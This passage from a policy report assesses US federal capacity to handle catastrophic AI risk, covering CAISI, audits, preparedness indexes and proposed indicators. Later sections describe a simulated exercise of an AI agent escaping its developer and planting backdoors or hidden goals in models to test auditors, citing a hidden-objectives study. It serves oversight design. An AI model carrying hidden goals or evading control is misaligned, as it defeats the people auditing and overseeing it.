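CAISI became less visible during these events. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. When the government ordered the most disputed AI restriction of the year three days later, CAISI could not tell the public what it had found.

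In a June 26 letter to the White House, Budd supported the NSA's work on cyber risks but argued that CAISI's published results also help private evaluators and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

The two assessments of Chinese models published in July show that the halt was incomplete. Officials may have relaxed the rule, or it may never have covered foreign models. The center had published little about American models since 2024, so it is hard to measure what the public lost. The most obvious loss is an official account of Fable's safeguards.

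The Associated Press reported in November that the center had an informal reporting line to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Informal arrangements produce few written records, so it is also hard to know how much the center's daily work has changed.

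Critics of the arrangement fear the White House will politicize the center's findings, or have them altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but the June dispute shows how the pressure could arise. By Friday afternoon the president's closest advisers had committed to the position that Fable was dangerous. If the center had answered to them, its staff would have found it awkward to report that evening that older models could do the same things.

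Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June case also supports the point about prominence. CAISI had tested Fable but had only a marginal role in the decision, while Cairncross's office was directly involved. If CAISI's staff had been involved too, they could at least have asked what Amazon's researchers had done and tried the same prompts on an older model before the letter went out. Over the summer, Transformer reported that the center was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards, which was some sign that its standing might recover.

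The argument about money is weaker because, by early December, the closer relationship had brought no known increase in CAISI's budget. The administration had requested $27 million months before the relationship became closer. Influence is the more plausible benefit, but it would be worth much less if officials could also decide which results others see. Outsiders can check the methods in CAISI's published evaluations, but not the advice it gave about Fable in June.

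## How has U.S. capacity been assessed so far?

The 2026 cases tested only the parts of the government that happened to be involved. Several groups have tried to assess federal capacity more systematically, through expert reviews, official audits, and country rankings. Most of this work measures only part of the government's ability to contain a catastrophe, or measures something else.

### An expert review from before Mythos

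Outside experts can ask directly whether the government could cope. IFP's cost model and the 2024 paper on AI emergencies each address part of that question. The broadest attempt is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS published on November 20, 2025, about five months before Mythos.

CNAS divides the job of managing catastrophic AI risks into three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to detect and understand what new models can do and what that means for national security. Policy agility is the ability to change rules, or use existing powers, as quickly as the risks change. Incident response is the ability to contain a serious AI incident and learn from it.

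CNAS describes the existing capacities, names the gaps and makes nine recommendations, but it doesn't grade the capacities. The table sorts its main findings, which were current on November 1, 2025.

| Capacity | In place | Partly in place | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; weapons expertise at the Energy Department | CAISI's mandate, without enough money to carry it out; information from Google and xAI | Legal protection for AI whistleblowers; a plan for compulsory testing and reporting |
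| Policy agility | Emergency laws; CISA's directives to civilian agencies | Better information sharing under the AI Action Plan | An interagency group on AI and national security; plans for changing policy when a model crosses a threshold |
| Incident response | CISA's cyber playbooks and 2024 exercises | AI updates to the playbooks; an AI information-sharing center | A working body to review incidents; a full federal definition of an AI incident |

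CNAS considered even the working arrangements fragile. One frontier developer had reportedly received legal advice against helping the government test for weapons risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. A company that looks hard for dangers in its model can also make the model seem riskier than those of rivals that stay silent. The laws were also fragile, as Congress let two lapse on September 30, 2025, before later extending them. These were the main powers of the Defense Production Act and the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

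Most of the evidence on policy agility is about delay. A typical federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final rule. The government's plan for major cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision.

For incident response, CNAS draws on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks. After Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts in 2023, the board blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", a conclusion Microsoft had not reached in public. But the board's members worked part-time and couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and it completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CNAS proposes a similar board for AI incidents, with full-time members and subpoena power.

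CNAS cites public documents throughout, so readers can check the facts behind these judgments. But it has no rule for how much information sharing is enough or how fast a policy must change, so readers can't repeat the judgments. Its appendix on CAISI's budget also leaves much to opinion. CNAS would give the center $59.2 million a year, including $34.2 million for 100 employees, while IFP arrived at $84 million and about 185 employees. The two groups assume almost the same cost per employee, so they mainly disagree about how many people the work takes. CNAS assigns ten experts each to cyber risks, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, but doesn't derive those numbers from a workload.

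The events of 2026 are a rough check on CNAS's judgments. CNAS was right about incident review, because OpenAI and two private groups ended up explaining the Hugging Face attack. It was also right that officials lacked plans tied to thresholds, since they improvised the decision on Fable. But the government could act faster than CNAS suggests. CNAS's survey of powers that could speed up a response doesn't include the export control letter that took Fable offline within a day.

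Some findings also went out of date. Google and xAI, whose cooperation had been unclear, both had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. An expert review is a good way to find gaps and explain why they matter, but it can't reliably show whether capacity rose or fell from one year to the next, because a second group of experts might judge more strictly.

### What auditors check

GAO can interview officials and read documents that outside experts never see. Its auditors judge what an agency did against criteria from laws, federal guidance or accepted practice, and they have to show which criteria they used.

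The clearest example is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of how agencies assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. President Biden's 2023 order had required these assessments, and nine agencies produced 17 of them. GAO's criteria were six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk, and it checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO. An assessment fully met a criterion only if it covered every element.

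| Activity | Assessments that fully met it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

The agencies could list uses of AI and possible safeguards, but they couldn't say which risks deserved attention first. The level of risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and only one assessment identified likelihood. If an agency lists both a faulty AI model that misreads water quality and an AI-aided attack that shuts down treatment plants, it has little basis for deciding where to spend its money without knowing how likely each one is.

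The agencies had some excuse, because they had only 90 days and Homeland Security's instructions didn't cover all six activities. Homeland Security agreed to improve the instructions, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026. Homeland Security had paused related work during a wider review of infrastructure policy and expected to finish by March 31, 2027, more than two years after both the audit and the end of the order that required the assessments.

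Others could reproduce GAO's results but not CNAS's. However, GAO's criteria concern whether a document contains the expected parts. An official could supply a missing likelihood by writing "2 percent a year" beside an AI-aided attack on the power grid, with no evidence for the number. That official could get more credit under GAO's criteria than a careful agency that gave a wide range or explained why it couldn't estimate the likelihood, though either might be reasonable for an event that has never happened.

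Audits of the workforce are also narrower than they first appear. According to FEDweek, GAO found that the Pentagon had not assigned responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce, so the Pentagon couldn't reliably count its specialists. For an April 2026 audit of federal AI purchases, officials told GAO that they had difficulty finding data scientists to judge contractors' proposals. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, reached a similar conclusion. Its *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) calls federal AI use a fast-growing system built on "a foundation of sand", partly because of insufficient technical talent. These findings support the view that expertise is scarce, but they concern buying and using AI, which an agency can do competently without being able to tell whether a model would help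 someone make a nerve agent.

OPM, which runs the Tech Force and is one of the agencies supposed to fix the shortage, had not carried out a 2023 recommendation to plan for skills gaps, according to GAO. In November 2025, OPM's inspector general, who audits the agency from within, warned that staff cuts had created immediate gaps in what the agency could do.

An audit can also lead to a remedy that weakens an agency. In September 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general found that ineligible employees had received a CISA pay incentive. CISA later ended the incentive while the agency was short of staff.

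Auditors also don't always get the cooperation they need. GAO reports that the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office both declined to meet its staff for a 2025 audit of federal AI requirements and oversight bodies, although the science office sent written comments. None of these audits covers CAISI's tests or the advice CAISI gave on a particular model. GAO would be well placed to review both, since it can handle classified material and doesn't answer to the president.

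### A catastrophic-risk report every ten years

Congress has required one official assessment of global catastrophic risk itself. A 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate it. The legal text in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* set a one-year deadline for the first report to Congress and requires another every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.

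Homeland Security gave the analysis to a research center that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs for it. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It treated AI partly as something that could make other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, more likely. RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The analysis came out in October 2024, ten months after the law's deadline for the report to Congress.

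RAND's work is useful for deciding which dangers need a plan, but it measures the size of the hazards, not the government's ability to manage them. If the estimated risk from AI fell by half, a reader couldn't tell from that figure whether CAISI had improved or the experts had become less worried about the technology. The ten-year schedule also suits supervolcanoes better than AI, which is a problem because the next report isn't due until 2033.

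According to *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier version of the bill would have assessed capacity more directly by having an interagency committee judge whether the government's plans to keep operating through a catastrophe were adequate. The final law calls for a response strategy and an exercise to test it. A well-run exercise would be more informative about capacity than the 30-year estimates.

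### What a high AI ranking measures

The United States does very well in international rankings of AI readiness. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, ranked it third among 174 countries, behind Singapore and Denmark. The index has four parts: digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labor policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The part that sounds closest to risk management, regulation and ethics, mostly concerns whether a country's laws can adapt to digital businesses and whether its government is effective in general. These choices are sensible because the IMF designed the index to show which economies could benefit from AI.

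The Global AI Index, which ranks the United States first, has a similar emphasis. Its 2024 edition combines 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, according to the data site Voronoi. One component is called "government strategy", but Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* says this measures planned spending in areas such as training and research infrastructure. On another component, countries score higher if they have a large commercial AI sector.

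Some of the indicators in these indexes can improve while the government becomes less able to manage catastrophic risk. If Congress closed CAISI, the country's scores would hardly change, because CAISI's $10 million is a tiny part of American AI spending. If a company then announced a new frontier laboratory in Texas, the scores might rise, although the government would have one more developer to watch and nobody to test its models.

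GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a method for this kind of comparison. It groups the relevant factors into science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy, and analysts choose a goal before they choose indicators. It also separates "drivers", which cause or enable an outcome, from "signals", which show progress toward it. These practices would help with almost any measurement, but GAO built the framework to compare how well countries develop and use AI, and it defines "competitive" as performing as well as or better than other nations. Rank is a poor guide to safety because the top-ranked country could still be unprepared.

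### First in the world for pandemics

The coronavirus pandemic showed how little a country's rank for preparedness can mean. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit compiled it from public information, using 140 questions about prevention, detection, response, health systems, international commitments and the wider risk environment. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, more than double the average of 40.2. The organizations warned that no country was fully prepared, but in February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference on the coronavirus.

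The United States had scored 98.2 for detecting and reporting outbreaks. That same February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent state laboratories test kits with a faulty component, and most of them couldn't test for the virus for several weeks. The country did have the excellent laboratories and scientists that its score implied, but the index couldn't show that one agency's mistake would hold up the rest of the system.

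Haider and colleagues reported in *Epidemiology and Infection* in 2020 that higher scores on the index were not associated with faster detection or fewer deaths. The index's defenders replied that such comparisons are unfair to rich countries, which tend to score high but also have older populations and better records of deaths.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. In each of two countries, the virus infects a tenth of the population and kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of younger infected people. One country has 20 percent of its population over 65 and records 90 percent of its COVID-19 deaths. The other has 4 percent over 65 and records 30 percent. The older country would report about 97 deaths per 100,000 people and the younger one about 9, even though both controlled infection equally well and infected people of the same age faced the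 same risk of death.

In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that officials missed, and adjusting them for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, so they had a stake in the result, but the corrections are reasonable.

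The dispute isn't over, because a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It, too, adjusted for age and used estimated infections instead of official counts. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with lower infection rates. The two studies measured different outcomes, and both relied on modeled estimates for countries with poor records, which may explain part of the disagreement.

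Even if the more favorable findings are right, an index may distinguish a country with almost no laboratories from one with many, yet fail to predict how the best-equipped countries will do. The United States had far more excess deaths per person than several rich countries with lower scores. An AI index that awarded points for having a testing center, a taskforce and an incident playbook would probably have the same flaw. In June 2026, for example, it would have given the government credit for a center that had tested Fable, although officials made their decision with little input from the center.

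AI researchers also can't check an index the way epidemiologists did with COVID-19, which reached nearly every country within months and gave researchers well over a hundred cases to compare. An AI catastrophe might happen once, or in one country, so anyone building a measure has to test its parts against smaller incidents and exercises.

### Visits, targets and exercises

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation relies on visits instead of public documents. A country volunteers and scores itself, and then a team of foreign experts spends about a week questioning officials and visiting facilities. The experts and the country's officials agree on scores from 1 to 5 for dozens of indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. A 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity, and a 5 means it can also sustain it. The United States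 went through an evaluation in 2016.

Visitors can find problems that don't show up on a website, such as a laboratory that has the right machines but nobody trained to run them on weekends. The evaluation also ends with specific priorities for improvement, which are more useful to a health ministry than a rank. However, visitors negotiate the scores with their hosts, who may push for higher ones. Haider and colleagues found that these scores didn't track early COVID-19 outcomes either. Their study has the same problems with age and reporting, but it is still a reminder that visiting experts can see whether a system exists more easily than whether leaders will use it well. WHO encourages countries to supplement the visits with simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies. For AI, visitors would need security clearances to see much of the relevant work, which would limit who could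 take part.

FEMA measures preparedness against what a disaster would require. Every three years, states and other jurisdictions that receive certain preparedness grants choose the threats that concern them most, estimate the likely effects, and set numerical targets. Each year they report how far short they fall. A state might decide, for example, that it must shelter 5,000 people within 24 hours of an earthquake. If it has staff and supplies for 3,500, the gap is 1,500 people. The state then reports whether the cause is a lack of planning, organization, equipment, training or exercises, and how it intends to close the gap.

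This approach works for disasters that haven't happened because planners don't have to predict when an earthquake will come. They only have to decide what the state should be able to do if it does. The approach also shows progress from year to year, which CNAS's review can't do. But the target is only as good as the scenario behind it, and planners know much more about earthquakes than about runaway AI agents. The states also grade themselves, and a state that hopes for more grant money has a reason to report large gaps, while a governor seeking reelection may prefer to report small ones.

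Exercises are a check on self-assessments and indexes. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran one called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus spreading from China and killing more than half a million Americans. Participants from federal agencies and a dozen states argued over who was in charge and discovered that they lacked money, supplies and a clear way to get more. The department's draft report on these problems is dated October 2019, the same month the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first.

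The exercise revealed confusion that 140 questions about plans and institutions had largely missed, because it made officials try to work together. One exercise is limited evidence, though, especially when people remember it because its scenario came close to what happened next. The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came about three months after the draft, too soon for the government to fix most of the problems the exercise had exposed.

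## What would a sound measure of this capacity look like?

Waiting for a real catastrophe is no way to find out whether the government can manage one, and quiet years reveal very little. Suppose a well-prepared government faces a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a badly prepared one faces 2 percent. The first would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time, and the second about 82 percent. Someone who began with no opinion would need about 295 quiet years before the odds reached 20 to 1 that the government was the well-prepared one:

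n = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 295

A useful measure therefore has to rely on evidence from before a catastrophe.

### From money to safety

Evaluators often describe a public program as a chain. Inputs are what the program receives, such as money, staff and computers. Processes are how people use the inputs. Outputs are what the program produces, such as tests and warnings, and outcomes are its effects on the world.

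For example, Congress might pay for two more biologists at CAISI (an input). They write and check questions about toxins (a process), test a new model on them, and warn the White House that its answers are useful for making a toxin (outputs). The developer then fixes the model, and nobody uses it to make a toxin (an outcome). The biologists are easy to count, but they might spend the year on something else. The outcome matters most, but it might have been the same without their work, since perhaps nobody was trying to make a toxin.

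Political scientists disagree about which link best shows what they call state capacity, roughly a government's ability to carry out its goals. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, describes four kinds of measure: procedures, such as hiring on merit; resources and professional skill; outputs, such as pupils' test scores; and autonomy, an agency's freedom from detailed political instructions. (Some of his outputs are outcomes in the chain above.)

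Fukuyama rejects outputs as a measure, mainly because they depend on much besides the government. An American study in the 1960s found that pupils' results depended far more on family and friends than on what schools received. Similarly, a year without AI-aided attacks on hospitals might be due to Anthropic's safeguards or to luck. Two public-sector specialists agree with Fukuyama in the World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?*, arguing that the quality of a public service lies in what it adds to the final result, which is notoriously hard to work out.

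Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, add that judging a state by its effects on society can confuse unwillingness with inability. Officials who leave a risky model on sale may lack the power to stop its sale, or may have decided that its benefits are worth the risk.

The opposing camp thinks governments get too much credit for looking capable. Rotberg (2014), in *Good Governance Means Performance and Results*, wants to measure the services governments deliver. Andrews (2014), in *An ends-means approach to looking at governance*, would start with what citizens need from a government and only then ask how it is organized. He observes that many governments adopt the recommended systems without getting better results. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this "isomorphic mimicry", copying the outward form of a working institution to hide how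 little works inside.

AI catastrophes are too rare to measure outcomes directly, but counting offices and plans would reward agencies that only look capable. The best evidence lies between the two, in what officials produce and how quickly and well they produce it. Staged incidents can also provide something close to an outcome. Their organizers create the hazard, so they know when it began and what it would have done without a response, which removes much of Fukuyama's objection.

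Capacity can also go unnoticed for years. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* calls it "latent", because a state doesn't always use all the capacity it has. Fukuyama's example is the United States, which raised far more in taxes during the world wars than it chose to in peacetime. The export control letter of June 2026 is similar, because few people had counted such a letter among the government's powers over AI models.

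Hanson and Sigman deal with this statistically. They treat capacity as a hidden quantity and infer it from the many visible indicators it influences, much as CAISI infers a model's ability from its test results. Their yearly estimates cover most countries from 1960 to 2015. The method needs data from many countries over many years, so it can't be used on a handful of young offices in one country.

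Brambor et al., in *The Lay of the Land*, focus on information as a resource of the state, which suits AI because the companies hold most of the information. Fukuyama argues for measuring autonomy too. He thinks agencies do badly both when politicians micromanage them and when nobody controls them, and that more skilled agencies should have more freedom. The number of engineers at CAISI would therefore be an incomplete measure of its capacity if officials could rewrite the engineers' findings.

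### Indicators for the five functions

The World Bank specialists suggest that an indicator should capture behavior rather than legal form, measure something that affects results, point to a specific remedy, and come out the same whoever does the measuring. Under the first criterion, an indicator could record whether CISA answered the emergency call in 20 minutes, but not whether it has an AI playbook.

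The indicators in the next table are this report's own, based on those criteria and on the weak points that the events of 2026 exposed. No agency has adopted the set.

| Function | Indicator | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what is coming | Time from a model's completion to government access | Days | Developers' records, CAISI and NSA logs |
| See what is coming | Serious incidents that officials knew about before the public did | Percent | Agency logs, compared with company disclosures |
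| See what is coming | Error in officials' six-month forecasts of model abilities | Points on a fixed test | Dated forecasts in GAO's keeping |
| Test and judge | Frontier releases that government testers examined beforehand, for each family of risk | Percent | CAISI and NSA records, developers' safety documents |
| Test and judge | Planted weaknesses that testers found, with their false alarms | Percent | Outside referee |
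| Test and judge | Technical posts filled | Percent | Agency staffing records |
| Decide | Time from a serious finding to a decision | Hours | Dated test reports and decision memos |
| Decide | Decisions for which officials had the testers' unedited report | Percent | Decision memos |
| Act | Time from a decision to its effect | Hours | Company and agency logs |
| Act | Federal systems repaired by CISA's deadline | Percent | Agencies' reports to CISA |
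| Recover | Time to contain a simulated incident | Hours | Exercise logs |
| Recover | Time from an incident to an independent account of its cause | Days | Review reports |
| Recover | Weaknesses from the last exercise that agencies fixed within a year | Percent | GAO follow-up |

Each indicator needs a strict definition. For example, the day a developer first lets its own staff or agents use a model for real work is a better starting point than the model's "completion". A loss of control could begin that day, while "completion" is vague because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run. "Access" should mean access to a version without safeguards, with enough time to test it. Someone also has to decide in advance which releases count as frontier, or officials could leave out the ones they missed.

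The indicators work best when applied to one office at a time. Fukuyama points to a study of more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, some of which were "islands of excellence" that a national average would hide. OPM already collects *Time-to-Hire data* for 24 agencies, but an average for the whole Commerce Department would barely reflect hiring at CAISI, which has a few dozen staff.

### Why an average hides a missing function

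It is tempting to combine the indicators into one score. Suppose outside reviewers used them to give each function a score from 0 to 4:

- 0: no office has the task or the means to do it
- 1: an office has the task or a plan, but no record of carrying it out
- 2: officials have carried it out in real cases, with a serious gap
- 3: officials carry it out reliably and on time for all three families of risk
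- 4: officials have also passed unannounced tests that outsiders designed and marked

The next table compares three imaginary governments. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5)

| Government | See | Test | Decide | Act | Recover | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
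| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.03 | 1 |

Government B has a higher arithmetic mean than A. But B can see a dangerous model spreading and not stop it, because it has no way to carry out a decision. The arithmetic mean lets a surplus in one area make up for a deficit in another, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls compensability.

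The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same problem with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Until 2010 the index used the arithmetic mean, which treated the three as perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains. It then switched to the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) compares two sets of scores, (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but the geometric mean of the uneven set is 0.36.

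An average can overstate a government's capacity to handle an emergency, because the functions involved depend on one another. If four of them each work 95 percent of the time and a fifth works 20 percent of the time, the average is 80 percent, but all five work together only about 16 percent of the time, assuming their failures are independent. NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) objected to letting one score near zero pull down the whole Human Development Index, however good the others are, because in practice this makes poor African countries look worse. That objection is fair for human development, since a long life is worth having even in a poor country, but it has less force for emergency functions that depend on one another.

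The geometric mean still isn't strict enough, because it scores Government C, which has never used its plan for acting, slightly above A, which does everything reliably. Only the minimum puts A clearly first. Using the minimum also requires fewer assumptions about the scores. Taking either mean requires treating the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and nobody has shown that they are equal.

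The minimum score doesn't change when a government improves everything except its worst function, and it is a little too harsh because the functions can partly stand in for each other. With enough warning, for example, hospitals can repair their systems even if nobody can stop the model. The best solution is to publish all five scores and draw attention to the lowest. Andrews similarly recommends assessing whole countries with a dashboard of indicators and a written account instead of a single number.

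Public evidence supports only some of the scores for the United States in early December 2026.

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| See what is coming | Unknown | Companies gave the first known warnings in 2026, but intelligence reports are secret |
| Test and judge | 2 | CAISI has tested many models, but its published work covers biology thinly |
| Decide | 2 | Officials decided on Fable within a day, but without public criteria and with little input from CAISI |
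| Act | 2 | An export control letter took Fable offline, but a letter can't recall published weights |
| Recover | Unknown | Federal agencies have not said what they did after the attack on Hugging Face |

These scores are rough, and another reviewer could reasonably give "decide" a 1. With two functions unknown, the arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 and the minimum anywhere from 0 to 2, so a single figure for the country would be mostly a guess. The three functions that scored 2 also need different remedies, since more biologists would improve testing but would not help with published model weights.

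### Measuring speed against the technology

A delay of three months matters more when models improve quickly. One common yardstick is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) both put the doubling time for measures of this kind at about four months. If task length doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by:

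growth = 2^(d / T)

Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by Starr, OPM's chief information officer. Agencies typically begin work on a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year starts. The table also shows the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
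|---|---|---|
| Average hiring period (87 days) | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Budget cycle (18 months) | 23 times | 6 times |
| Three years | 512 times | 35 times |

At the faster rate, if models can handle eight-hour tasks when a manager asks for a new tester, they can handle 13-hour tasks when the tester arrives. If the manager first needs money from the next budget, models can handle tasks of about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work, by the time hiring starts.

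The larger figures are extrapolations and could easily be wrong. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The comparison is still useful because it can show that a government is falling behind even as its statistics improve. Hiring took 101.2 days on average in fiscal 2023, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*, so it has since become about two weeks faster. But if the doubling time fell from seven months to four over the same period, hiring time would have had to fall to 58 days to keep pace.

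A sound measure should therefore report delays both in days and as a share of the current doubling time. Timing each stage separately also helps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the earlier average of 101 days into 55 days before the candidate accepts an offer and 46 days from acceptance to the first day of work. Faster interviews alone would not shorten the second period.

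### Unannounced exercises and planted problems

An unannounced exercise gives the strongest evidence of how officials would perform. A small group outside the agencies writes the scenario and tells only the few people who must know about the exercise to prevent accidents. In a version of the Friday night escape, for example, someone playing the developer's security chief calls the government. The organizers then record when the right office learns of the escape, when someone decides what to do, and when the simulated agent stops running.

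Suppose it takes 2 hours to notice the escape, 9 to reach an office that accepts responsibility, 3 to decide what to do, and 1 for a cloud company to suspend the account. Most of those 15 hours have nothing to do with technical skill, so doubling CAISI's staff would barely shorten the response. Agreeing in advance on a phone number to call might shorten it by more than half.

Unannounced tests are important because organizations perform better when they know a test is coming. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from Homeland Security's inspector general had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had training, equipment and written procedures, so an assessment based on those would have missed the problem.

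A referee can apply the same idea to model testing by secretly training a backdoor or a dangerous skill into an ordinary model and giving it to the testers along with some clean models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data, failed. Government testers are often in a similar position with closed models, so a test with planted problems could show how much their limited access hampers them.

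The referee has to count false alarms as well as successes, because a team that calls every model dangerous will find every planted problem. Suppose testers catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones, and one model in 20 is dangerous. Only about 30 percent of their warnings would then be correct:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

A president who had acted on two false warnings might well ignore the third. Ten planted problems would also be too few to measure the testers' success rate precisely, just as ten attempts were too few for Mythos. The referee would therefore need to combine results from several rounds.

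Both methods can only test for dangers that the organizers thought of. A backdoor that a referee installs in an afternoon may also be easier to find than one that a foreign intelligence service has spent a year hiding. Exercises take officials away from other work, and a badly run one could lead a cloud company to suspend a real customer. They are still worth running, even if each covers only one scenario, because even a single unanswered call gives officials something specific to fix. Wasil and colleagues recommend using the limitations found in drills to update both the plans and the crisis response system.

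### Gaming the numbers

Officials whose budget or reputation depends on a number will look for the easiest way to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, in the early 2000s, English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The four hours began only when a patient entered the building, so some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target.

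Several indicators in the proposed set would be just as easy to game. CAISI could test every frontier model before release but spend only an hour on each. An agency could raise the share of its technical positions that are filled to 100 percent by eliminating the vacant ones. OPM measures hiring time from when a manager's need for a new employee is validated in the system, so an agency could appear to hire faster by delaying validation.

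A sound assessment would pair each measure of speed or quantity with a measure of quality. For example, it should report the share of model releases tested beside the share of planted weaknesses that testers found, because shallow tests would raise the first and lower the second. Auditors can also check a random sample of records, and exercise organizers can change the scenario each time.

Unrealistic targets do harm even when nobody cheats. Pritchett and colleagues call it "premature load bearing" when a young institution faces highly unrealistic expectations, which can undermine its learning and its political support. If Congress required CAISI to test every release for every risk within 30 days, its staff could do little more than run superficial tests. A better first target might be to test a few models thoroughly each year and publish how many were skipped.

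### Secrecy and dependent assessors

Some results have to stay secret. Foreign spies would learn what to try from a report that CAISI missed most planted cyber backdoors. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves.

A reasonable compromise is to publish totals, delays and the dates of exercises, and to give Congress the methods and specific failures in a classified annex. The public report should also list every indicator that officials moved to the annex, with a date for reconsidering each one. Otherwise officials could use the annex to hide bad results. The annex would help only if congressional committees had cleared staff who understand model testing and read it.

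An assessor who works for the people being assessed has a reason to be lenient, so CAISI shouldn't grade its own planted tests, and a White House office shouldn't grade the White House's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a larger CAISI, with yearly performance reports to Congress, a GAO review after three years, and a National Academies study of whether the center's science is sound. GAO is independent enough to do its review, and the National Academies can recruit scientists able to judge whether a test of biological knowledge measures anything useful.

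The weakness of this plan is that its reports and reviews are too infrequent. At the faster doubling rate, task length would grow eightfold between yearly reports and 512-fold before GAO's review. Agencies should report the simpler indicators every quarter and face at least one unannounced exercise a year. The slower reviews can cover questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether the center's methods are sound.

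The referee for planted tests needs both technical skill and independence. A national laboratory or a university group could do the job if no AI developer funded it and CAISI couldn't choose or dismiss it. The referee should send its results to Congress and CAISI on the same day, so that nobody can soften them before Congress sees them.

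## Where should the capacity sit, and what powers should go with it?

A referee can show how good the government's testers are, but Congress or the president still has to decide which department employs them and what officials may do with a bad result. Four questions help compare the five main designs: whether developers will hand over unreleased models, whether the testers can use classified knowledge, whether they can report an unwelcome result without pressure from companies or politicians, and whether they can hire the people they need.

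### Writing CAISI into law

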